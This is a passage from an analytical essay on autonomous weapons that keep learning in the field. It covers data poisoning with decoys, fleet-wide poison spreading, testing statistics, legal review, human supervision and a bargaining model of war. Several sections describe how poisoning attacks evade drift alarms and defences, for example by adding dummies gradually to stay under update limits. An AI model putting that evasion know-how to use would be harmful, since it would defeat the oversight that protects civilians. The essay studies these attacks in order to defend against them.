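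An army could block this by rejecting any update that moves the threshold by more than 0.1, but an enemy could evade that limit by adding dummies gradually. If it starts with three dummies per hundred vehicles and adds one more at each update until there are ten, the threshold never moves by more than 0.08 at a time, yet still ends up at 0.64. A check that compares each version with the one people tested would detect the shift at the second update, but it would also block large changes that the drone needs, as in fog. The same trick in reverse would make the drone flag more civilian vehicles, which an enemy might want if the drone's owner would take the blame.

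*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks by frequency and strength. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to time, and bounded if its strength grows more slowly than that, or not at all. The attack with gradual dummies is frequent and bounded. The theory assumes an attacker who knows the current model and its data, which is a stronger opponent than most armies would face.

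A slow attack is less likely to be detected, but it is not necessarily more powerful. When Su and colleagues compared poison that arrived in bursts with poison spread evenly, the bursts usually did slightly more damage.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested how slowly an error can grow and still trigger an alarm. Simulated robots received speed readings that became gradually less accurate, while a monitor compared each new reading with its prediction. Below a certain rate of change the alarms almost never went off, and slightly above it they almost always did. Larger prediction models left that rate essentially unchanged. No type of alarm detected errors that swung regularly up and down, at any strength tested. A one-legged hopping robot sometimes fell about 25 steps after the errors began, before the alarm had the roughly 50 steps of data it needed.

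This is a single-author preprint, and it does not study attackers or software that learns during use. Each run lasted only 700 steps after the errors began, so some of the slow errors might have set off an alarm in a longer run. The hopping robot fell about half the time even with almost no error. Still, an attacker who slowly poisons the training data faces the same sort of alarm and, unlike a failing sensor, can choose a rate too slow to trigger it.

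However, older evidence suggests that poisoning can fail. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison software that detects attacks on industrial plants. The software regularly retrained on new sensor readings that hadn't set off an alarm. The attacker knew everything about the model and could work gradually. The poisoning worked for some types and sizes of attack in simple artificial data, but it failed for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used set of real plant data.

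In an industrial plant, the laws of physics link the sensor readings, so a false water level has to be consistent with the readings from nearby pumps and valves. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that this makes such software harder to poison than image recognition. A drone that compared its camera images with heat and radar readings might gain some of the same protection, because a dummy would have to resemble a real target on all three, but their experiment didn't test this. A drone that relies on one camera can't make that comparison.

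### One corrupted drone in a fleet

When drones share what they learn, poisoning can spread to drones that never saw the decoys. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated ten units that adapted to distorted photographs and pooled the changes to their models. An attacker controlled five of the units and poisoned half of the pictures in each of their batches. The table gives the accuracy of the other five units on a set of photographs with a hundred categories.

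| Adaptive method | Sharing | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | No | 69% | 67% |
| TENT | Yes | 68% | 55% |
| CoTTA | No | 66% | 62% |
| CoTTA | Yes | 66% | 51% |

A fixed model scored between 53% and 54%, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of adaptation for TENT and left CoTTA worse than no adaptation. Three other ways of merging the changes gave nearly the same results. The honest units lost a few points even without sharing, when the poison should not have reached them, so something else may explain a small part of the loss.

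Su and colleagues' attack barely harmed CoTTA when it ran on its own, but in a fleet, attacks harmed it more than they harmed TENT. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that CoTTA updates more parameters. An army that chose CoTTA because it held up under attack in a single drone could therefore make its fleet more vulnerable.

Even without an attack, the honest units in this test did about as well alone as they did with sharing. Sharing might help a real fleet more, because one drone could pass on what it learned about a new type of cage before the others encountered it, but the test did not include such a case. An enemy would also find it hard to take control of half a fleet, though it may not need to. It can place decoys along a road that many drones watch, and each drone will then share what it wrongly learned from them, even though the enemy does not control it.

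The damage in these tests grew with the number of corrupted units and the share of poisoned pictures. Under the same attack, overall accuracy was also lower with smaller batches. It was 63% when each unit learned from 200 pictures at a time and 47% when it learned from ten. Waiting for more pictures before each update would reduce the effect of the poisoned pictures, but it would also slow learning.

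### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

If a defence works against today's attack, the enemy may simply change the attack. Tests are therefore much more informative when the attacker knows about the defence or at least gets a chance to respond.

Wu and colleagues replaced the ordinary model with one trained on malicious pictures. This cut the attack's success rate by about 80% when a batch contained eight malicious pictures, but with 32 the rate was above 70% again. They also mixed the batch averages with the averages from training, which an attacker can't alter. Their best combination cut the success rate against an ordinary model by about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but they warn that an attack with enough malicious pictures could still succeed.

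Nguyen and Nguyen tested several defences against their marked pictures. Discarding pictures the software was unsure about did not help, because it was more confident about the malicious pictures than about ordinary ones. Replacing averages with medians, which are less sensitive to a few extreme values, still let about 80% of attacks succeed. CoTTA's slow averaging worked best, cutting the success rate to about 13%. But when the attacker applied ordinary changes such as blurring and cropping to the malicious pictures, the rate rose to 41%. These changes were not designed to defeat CoTTA, so an attacker who had studied the defence might have done better.

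Evading a defence can also weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter that looks for poisoned pairs of pictures and captions before training. Altering the pictures to evade the filter weakened two of the attacks so much that they succeeded less than 10% of the time, even with no filter in place. A third attack became harder to detect and lost none of its effect. The filter makes the enemy's work harder, but an army would not know beforehand which kind of attack it was facing.

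Catching data poisoning early matters more for a weapon than for most software. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes screening the data before training, making the training itself robust, and monitoring the finished model. It calls monitoring a late defence because the model may behave harmfully before anyone diagnoses it. The loitering drone, for example, could strike a bus. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) proposes checking for poison after each round of learning and undoing the round if any is found. A drone could do this between flights, before the updated model selects any targets.

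Undoing a round of learning helps against poisoning only if the alarm responds to the poisoned data. In tests on networks of internet-connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found no clear overlap between a drift detector's alarms and the data whose labels the attacker had flipped. A drone that undid its learning at every such alarm might discard something useful it had learned about winter and keep what it had learned from the poisoned data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on programs that recognise malicious software work differently against the separate detectors that watch for drift. Adding a detector may therefore stop an attack aimed only at the recognition program, but an enemy who knows about the detector can plan an attack on both.

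The people who label the recordings provide another kind of check, since an analyst can compare a suspicious tank with yesterday's satellite picture or ask why it never moves. But a good dummy is designed to fool people, and if the analyst labels it as a tank, periodic retraining will teach the mistake to every drone that receives the next release.

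## Whether testing, legal review and supervision can keep up with a changing weapon

An army can try to guard against drift or poisoned data by testing its weapons, having lawyers review them and having people supervise them in use. Each check normally covers one version of the software, but a weapon that learns in the field may already be running another version when the check ends.

### What Article 36 requires

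Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state must do this before soldiers use the weapon, during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The article prescribes no procedure, and only a handful of states are publicly known to carry out such reviews. One is the United States, which began reviewing weapons before the Protocol existed and is not a party to it.

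An autonomous weapon's software partly decides whether a target is lawful, so the reviewer has to consider the law of targeting as well as the law on the weapon itself. There is no agreed limit on how often the software may be wrong. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for a "reasonable belief" about the target, and at least two states tell their forces to be reasonably certain, but neither phrase translates into a number of mistakes per thousand vehicles. A state that wants to test a weapon has to choose that number itself.

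A strict reading of Article 36 would require the reviewer to assess, before deployment, everything a weapon might learn in the field. The reviewer would have to foresee each situation that could change the software, work out the change, and decide whether the resulting behaviour was lawful. That is probably impossible unless the learning is very narrow.

Many lawyers therefore favour repeating the review after deployment. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described growing support for this in 2021. A state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, and developers would then monitor it in use, report to regulators and correct what went wrong. The ICRC argues that Article 36 also covers an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, which supports the legal basis for repeated reviews. It presumably had engineers' modifications in mind, but the argument applies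 equally to changes the software makes to itself.

Repeated reviews can still come too late. If the loitering drone learns a new behaviour on Monday and lawyers examine that behaviour on Friday, the drone has fought for four days in a way that nobody reviewed. The reviews satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. Developers would have to restrict the learning enough for reviewers to be confident that they had covered both.

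Suppose a state decides that the drone may wrongly flag at most 4% of civilian vehicles. In tests it wrongly flags 2%, and the developers guarantee that learning will raise this rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points a day. The next review is then due within twenty days. If the tests were small and could only rule out rates above 3%, the review is due within ten days.

The weak point is the guarantee that the weapon's behaviour will stay within set limits. Hoang and colleagues found that limits on how far the parameters may move are a poor guide to how far the behaviour moves, and the speed of drift depends on traffic that the developers do not control. In the earlier threshold illustration, a single update raised the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged by six percentage points.

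Hua doubts that the law requires so much human control and endorses a test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller. Under this test, a weapon needs no further human control while it operates if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with humanitarian law. Hua adds that developers may one day be able to program a learning weapon to minimise civilian harm, and that the law would then oblige them to do so. Requiring human approval of each attack could lead to more deaths if the weapon made fewer mistakes than the person. This is a serious argument against approving every strike, but somebody still has to test the weapon to show that compliance is predictable, and test it again after it has changed.

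*Algorithmic fog of war* takes a stricter view, arguing that using a fully opaque model, whose reasoning people cannot follow, could violate the law because commanders cannot foresee what it will do and investigators cannot explain what it did. Testers can make up for some of this by measuring behaviour they cannot explain, but only while the model stays the same.

### Improving the means or changing the behaviour

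Lawyers could not review every update to a weapon that changes daily, so they need a way to tell which changes require a new review. One proposal distinguishes optimisation from modification. Learning is optimisation, and needs no new review, if the weapon pursues the same goal by better means and the improvement does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or exposes them to a different kind of risk, is modification and requires a new review.

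Learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank would count as optimisation, provided the weapon cannot also learn to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed. William Boothby, a British military lawyer, similarly accepts learning that makes a weapon better at detecting civilians but rejects learning that could loosen limits that reflect the law of targeting.

A single update can fall on both sides of this distinction. The first update in the threshold illustration made the drone catch more military vehicles but also wrongly flag more civilian ones. An engineer who counted the military vehicles would report an improvement toward an unchanged goal, even though a lawyer who counted the civilian ones would want a new review.

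An average error rate can also hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose there are fifty lorries on a road for every ambulance, and the drone wrongly flags 5% of the lorries and 1% of the ambulances. After a month of learning, the figures are 3% and 4%. The total number of mistakes has fallen by almost 40%, but an ambulance, which has special protection under the law, is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

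Limiting learning to harmless functions, such as navigation, may not prevent changes to a weapon's targeting. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that the same perception software can serve both navigation and target recognition. If a drone's software does both, an update that teaches it to distinguish a road from a river could also change which objects it classifies as tanks.

A state can apply the distinction if it sets measurable limits before deployment, such as a maximum rate of false flags for each kind of protected object and a minimum distance from civilians. A change that stays within every limit would be optimisation. But someone has to test the weapon after each update to check that it does, so the distinction reduces legal work but hardly reduces testing.

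The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, treats civilian systems that keep learning similarly. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. An army could list permitted changes in the same way, but it would want a learning weapon mainly for changes it could not predict.

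### How many trials a test needs

Suppose testers want to show that the drone wrongly flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles. They test it on n civilian vehicles, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of it making no mistakes would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at 299 vehicles, so about 300 error-free trials are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A stricter target or a single mistake increases the number of trials needed.

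| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A good weapon can fail such a test, because one that makes a mistake in one of every thousand trials on average has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without one.

After a material update, earlier test results apply to software that the weapon no longer uses. Testers can reasonably give those results some weight if the weapon's behaviour has barely changed, but they have to establish that first.

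A computer can run 3,000 recorded and labelled pictures through a new version in minutes, so the number of trials is not much of an obstacle. It is harder to get pictures that resemble this week's battlefield. Live trials are much slower. If the drone encounters ten civilian vehicles on each test flight, 299 trials take thirty flights.

Frequent testing gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck. A version with a true error rate of 1% will get through 299 trials without an error about one time in twenty. If an army tests a different version with that error rate on fresh pictures every night for thirty nights, and releases any that passes, the chance that it releases at least one is about 79%.

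Monitoring a weapon in service takes longer still. Suppose 2% of the drone's attacks hit the wrong object, and its owners want an alarm if the rate rises to 4%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of engagements is

n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is about 390. At the old rate, 390 attacks would include about eight mistakes, and at the new rate about sixteen. The owners would raise the alarm at thirteen, by which time the drone has attacked thirteen wrong objects.

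A drone that attacks twice a day would need more than six months to produce 390 results, and a hundred drones with the same model would need two days. If the owners checked the running total after every attack, a standard sequential test would need about 240 attacks on average to detect a doubled rate.

These calculations assume that the rate jumps to 4% and stays there. If it instead climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over the 390 attacks, it averages 3%, and the alarm has only about a 40% chance of going off. The record of past attacks also becomes less useful for predicting the next one as the weapon changes faster.

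### A thousand weapons that have learned different things

If 1,000 drones share a model, testers can test it once and pool the results of every attack. If each drone has learned on board, there are 1,000 models to test. Showing with 95% confidence that one drone's error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, so testing them all would take 299,000 trials after every round of learning. Even if every drone had an error rate of only 0.1%, about a quarter would fail by making at least one error in their 299 trials. If every drone had an error rate of exactly 1%, about fifty would still pass.

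A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm would also flag about 50 of every 1,000 drones in service that had not changed. To cut that to about one, the army would need roughly 1,000 confirmed engagements from each drone instead of 390, and few drones would last that long.

Testers could examine a random sample instead. If ten of the 1,000 drones had gone badly wrong, and the test always recognised a bad one, a random sample of about 260 would include at least one of the ten 95% of the time. After 260 clean results, the army could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than ten drones were bad, but it could not rule out a few bad ones or identify which to ground.

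Researchers have worked on weapons that report their own learning, so that reviewers know when to reexamine them. Testers could use these reports to find the drones that had changed most, if the reports got through the enemy's jamming.

### When nobody can confirm what the weapon hit

All of these numbers refer to confirmed results. After a strike behind enemy lines, an analyst may have only a few seconds of video showing a burning shape. If analysts can confirm one attack in four, collecting 390 confirmed results takes 1,560 attacks.

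Unconfirmed attacks may also differ from confirmed ones. Suppose analysts confirm the results of 200 of 390 attacks and find four mistakes, a rate of 2%. The true rate for all 390 could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 190 was a mistake, to 50%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the unconfirmed attacks probably include more of the difficult cases, such as covered vehicles and targets in smoke. If 6% of the unconfirmed attacks were mistakes, the overall rate would be about 4%, twice the rate among the confirmed attacks.

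Analysts can also be wrong about the attacks they confirm. If they recognise only half of the drone's mistakes, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 4% appears in the records as a rise from 1% to 2%, and detecting it takes about 790 attacks instead of 390. Analysts who start from the software's label, "armoured vehicle", may be especially likely to miss a mistake.

To correct the estimate, the army would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of attacks, including ones that seemed successful. If it only added data from another thousand attacks, with the same gaps, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong.

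### Alarms and reference models

Software can detect some problems even when no one knows the true outcome of each attack. An input alarm compares camera images with the training data and warns the crew when the images are unfamiliar. It could detect snow or a damaged lens, but it would probably miss a change in who drives the covered pickups, or drift in the recogniser if the images stayed ordinary.

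If such an alarm goes off for 1% of ordinary pictures and the drone passes 600 vehicles on a flight, the crew will get about six false alarms per flight and may soon ignore them. An alarm that updates its baseline for what counts as normal will stop warning about snow after a week of it, whether or not the recogniser has become reliable in snow.

Another option is to run the tested, fixed model alongside the learning one and record how often they disagree. When there are only two possible answers, the disagreement rate puts bounds on the learning model's error rate without any labels. If the fixed model misclassifies 5% of vehicles and the two models disagree on 3%, the learning model misclassifies between 2% and 8%.

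People also have fewer pictures to label. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is right, so people can find out which is better by checking only the disagreements, which make up 300 of the 10,000 pictures. If the learning model is right in 200 of the 300, it makes 100 fewer mistakes than the fixed one over the whole set. An army could use this to decide quickly whether to approve a new version.

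The comparison can't detect mistakes that both models make, and the bound depends on the fixed model's current error rate. If snow has raised that rate from 5% to 30%, the same 3% disagreement means the learning model misidentifies 27% to 33% of vehicles.

### Hard limits and earlier versions

Limits outside the learned software hold however badly the recogniser drifts. Besides the boundary, the time limit and the cap on attacks, developers could add a list of protected sites that the drone must not strike. The list would protect only the sites on it. The intelligence behind the Minab strike apparently did not show the school there, and a list with the same gap would not have protected it.

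Even if each of 1,000 drones is limited to two attacks, together they can make 2,000 before anyone reloads them. At an error rate of 2%, about forty of those attacks would hit the wrong object, and at 4% about eighty would. To contain the damage from a bad update, an army would need to limit how many drones could use a new version at once. Software companies often release an update to a few users first for the same reason.

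When something goes wrong, the army can restore an earlier version of the software if it has kept a copy of every version and a log of which one each drone was using at each moment. If the fleet updates daily and analysts take five days to notice a fault, going back one version won't remove it, and going back to the original discards what the drones have learned since. Drones out of radio contact will keep using the faulty version until they land.

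An army also has to be able to do this itself. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a June 2026 order by President Trump requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a national security AI system. This protects the armed forces from a supplier that changes or withdraws a model without their consent. It probably also means that a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault could warn the Pentagon but not withdraw the version on its own.

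### What a supervisor can catch

A person who can stop an attack may catch mistakes that the tests missed, but people are poor at watching a machine that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid. Students without the aid responded to 97% of certain important events, while students with it responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to report them. When the aid's recommendation conflicted with the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

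The subjects were students in a laboratory, not trained crews, and nobody's life depended on their answers. But better training would not change the fact that wrong proposals are rare. If 2% of a weapon's proposed attacks are wrong, a supervisor sees 49 good proposals for every bad one.

A weapon that keeps learning is harder to supervise because people learn from experience when to trust a system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that an update that made software more accurate could make the person and the software less accurate as a team, because the new version made mistakes in situations where users had learned to trust the old one. The crew of a drone that changes every night may never build up experience they can rely on.

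Workload also limits how carefully people can supervise a weapon. If a fleet proposes 200 attacks an hour and a careful check takes ninety seconds, checking them all takes five people. One person would have only eighteen seconds for each. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. Israel's army disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. Lavender was advisory software, and the officers were not rushing to stop an incoming missile. If the report is right, pressure to process many targets was enough to make human approval a formality.

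### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air defence system, can track, classify and fire on aircraft and missiles largely automatically while a crew supervises. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software did not learn in the field, so these cases show that supervision can fail even when the weapon does not change.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot had used criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet, and classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no reply to its electronic request for identification, and its links with other units were poor. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if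 they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a false missile track had appeared on the crew's screen. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, in case the battery had to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

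In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war that involved some sixty Patriot units, which gave the units possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A few hundred trials without a failure could not have ruled out one that happens once in a million observations.

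After Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could examine the system's classification criteria and see why a jet had met them. Crews could learn to expect that false alarm. If Patriot had been learning in the field, investigators would have needed a copy of the version that was running when it fired, and a warning to crews might have been out of date within days.

A Patriot system that learned in the field might in principle have corrected its own criteria. But someone would have had to label the supposed missile as an aircraft, and one shootdown is very little to learn from. Engineers could make the same correction by changing the criteria, testing them on recorded flights and sending the new version to every battery.

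### What national rules say about updates

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Biden administration revised in 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The directive also requires regression testing, which checks that functions that used to work still do, whenever a weapon's software changes after the first operational tests. New operating states require more tests, and the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions machine learning as a possible cause of such a change.

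Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. An approved weapon can need new approval if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

As written, these rules leave little room for a weapon that changes its own target recognition, but their practical effect depends largely on what counts as a new operating state. The term suggests a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking. A drone whose threshold has drifted still has the same modes, even if it wrongly flags more civilian vehicles, so an official who wanted to avoid new tests could argue that nothing covered by the directive had changed.

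The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version seems to have been announced by November, so the 2023 text is the latest that is publicly confirmed. The annual review could lead to an explicit rule on learning in the field, or to looser testing requirements.

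Other American documents point towards less supervision and quicker approval. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future.

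Counter-drone weapons are one example of faster approval. On 28 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum asking for legal reviews within ten days of the necessary information arriving, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request to use such a system must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy, so some details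 may have changed.

A ten-day legal review is quick for a fixed weapon, but a learning weapon that updated every night would have changed ten times before the review ended. The memorandum's safety rule could cover these updates if officials treated changed parameters as a changed configuration, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether they would. A mistake is less dangerous when the target is an unmanned drone, although the Patriot cases show that air defence can kill friendly crews.

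A separate instruction on military software took effect on 8 September. It treats AI-generated code as unverified, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. Those records would be very useful for tracing a fault in a learning weapon. But the rule covers code, and a weapon can learn to misidentify tractors without any change to its code. It would be odd to require human approval when AI rewrites a safety function but not when learning changes what that function does.

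The instruction also connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. This would suit periodic retraining, because each new version could go through the same tests before release. It would help much less with drones whose software changes on board and is never sent back for testing.

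Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017) found that the Pentagon's purchasing lagged behind commercial innovation and that the Pentagon underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are. Most of the 2026 measures address the slow purchasing. The Pentagon's new Project Agincourt, for example, is to try out a way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over its own operational tests. That could bring testers closer to the front, but the command would also be judging whether weapons it wanted quickly were ready.

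Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry's 2016 guidance treats a modified weapon as new if the modification changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that may matter legally. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) includes a British framework for human control across a weapon's whole life, and JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, also applies after the initial purchase. This approach could allow for repeated reviews of a learning weapon, but it does not appear to set a general error rate or a maximum interval between reviews.

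The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would have states test weapons with realistic simulations of their use and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These steps would apply throughout a weapon's life "as applicable", so each state would decide when a changed weapon needed new tests.

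## Whether such weapons make it easier to start a conflict

Armies test, review and supervise weapons so that they behave as intended during a war, but these safeguards don't stop leaders from starting one. A weapon that works as intended may make that decision easier if it takes the place of soldiers. Leaders' willingness to use force depends partly on the losses they expect, and voters often notice the deaths of their country's soldiers most.

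### Sending machines instead of soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to go to war because fewer people on the attacking side die. They assume, generously, that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. By this argument, a weapon that passes every legal review could still make wars more frequent.

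A government could invade a much weaker country with an army made up largely of machines and have few deaths to explain at home. Between rivals of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war. The danger increases as the weapons improve, because more capable machines can replace soldiers in more roles, so better engineering can't solve the problem and might make it worse.

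They also warn that deaths in additional wars could cancel out the lives saved in each one. A country that cannot kill enemy soldiers on the battlefield may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. The attacker would then lose civilians, which its leaders may not have expected when they decided to fight.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and some history, but they don't test them. They mainly propose banning armies from sending autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them. That would keep war politically difficult, but it asks a lot of soldiers, who would be kept in danger to restrain their own leaders. Their other proposals, such as placing independent observers in command centres and publishing detailed reports on how the weapons perform, would make it harder to fight unnoticed and would not put more troops at risk.

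People raised the same worry about remotely piloted drones, whose pilots are already out of danger. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote that armed drones may lower political thresholds for using force by creating the impression that it is less risky. Leaders decide whether to use force based on the risks they expect, which may be much lower than the real ones.

Unmanned systems may also keep conflicts small. A president who has no drones may have to choose between ignoring a provocation and sending pilots into danger. With drones, the president can watch the border more closely or destroy a single missile launcher. Fewer people die if this limited response replaces a larger operation, but a strike adds an attack if the president would otherwise have done nothing. Both probably happen, and it is hard to tell how often each does because nobody can observe what the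 same president would have done without drones.

### What cheaper fighting does to a bargain

A bargaining model of the kind the political scientist James Fearon popularized in the 1990s shows when lower costs lead to more war. Two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, the attacker wins it with probability p. Fighting costs the attacker c and the defender k, whoever wins. The defender knows k, but the attacker knows only that it lies between 0 and b, with every value equally likely.

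The attacker makes one demand, which the defender can accept or refuse. If the defender refuses, there is a war. The attacker could expect a share p from fighting, before costs. It demands p + d, where d is the amount it asks for beyond that share.

If the defender accepts, it keeps 1 − p − d. If it fights, it can expect 1 − p − k. It therefore fights whenever k is less than d, and the chance of that is d ÷ b. The attacker's expected result is

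(1 − d/b)(p + d) + (d/b)(p − c) = p + d − d(d + c)/b

A larger d brings the attacker more if the defender gives in, but makes the defender less likely to give in. The best d is where a small increase no longer changes the expected result:

1 − (2d + c)/b = 0, so d = (b − c)/2

The chance of war is d/b, which comes to

1/2 − c/(2b)

This holds as long as c is smaller than b. Otherwise, the attacker asks for nothing extra and there is no war.

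If the attacker's cost of fighting is 0.2 and the defender's is at most 0.4, the chance of war is 25%. If machines replace most of the attacker's soldiers and its cost falls to 0.05, the chance rises to about 44%. Other changes in cost give quite different results.

| What changes | Attacker's cost (c) | Defender's highest cost (b) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% |
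| Only the attacker's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Both fall to a quarter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Both fall by 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Only the defender's cost falls | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |

If only the attacker has the new weapons, war becomes more likely in the model, which supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues. If both sides have them, the result depends on how the weapons reduce each side's losses from fighting. If they reduce both sides' losses by the same proportion, the attacker is more willing to fight but knows that the defender is too, so it demands less and the chance of war stays at 25%. If they reduce both sides' losses by the same absolute amount, the chance rises almost as much as if only the attacker had the weapons. The claim that such weapons make war more likely between equals is therefore weaker than the claim about strong states attacking weak ones, but the model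 does not refute it.

If only the defender can fight more cheaply, war becomes less likely. A small country could discourage an attack by buying autonomous weapons to guard its coast, but a large neighbour with the same weapons might become more aggressive.

The model can also be used to test the warning that more wars would cancel out the lives saved. In the first row of the table, the attacker has a 25% chance of war and loses 0.2 if it happens, for an average loss of 0.05. When its loss per war falls to 0.05, its average loss drops to about 0.022, even though war is more frequent. The defender's average loss triples, from about 0.013 to 0.038, because it fights more often, including in cases where war does it more harm. The combined loss hardly changes, but the defender's share rises from a fifth to nearly two-thirds. These figures measure losses as leaders value them, not deaths. Even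 so, the warning looks about right for the two countries together, though it greatly understates the harm to the country under attack.

The defender also does worse in peace. If p is one half, the attacker demands 60% of the territory when its cost is 0.2 and 67.5% when its cost is 0.05. A defender that gives in therefore loses more land without a war, so counting only wars would miss part of the harm.

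Nobody has measured c or b for a real dispute, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model allows only one demand and treats war as a single event, whereas real governments make counteroffers and often use limited force. It leaves out allies, voters and revenge, and it assumes that both sides agree on who would probably win. Casualties are also only one part of c. If half of the attacker's cost of 0.2 came from lost trade and sanctions, removing every military death would lower the cost only to 0.1, and the chance of war would be 37.5%.

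RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a fuller model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each gives only a marginal incentive to fight. In the simple model above, a better chance of success would not change the chance of war if both sides knew about it, because the attacker would demand more and the defender would be willing to give up more.

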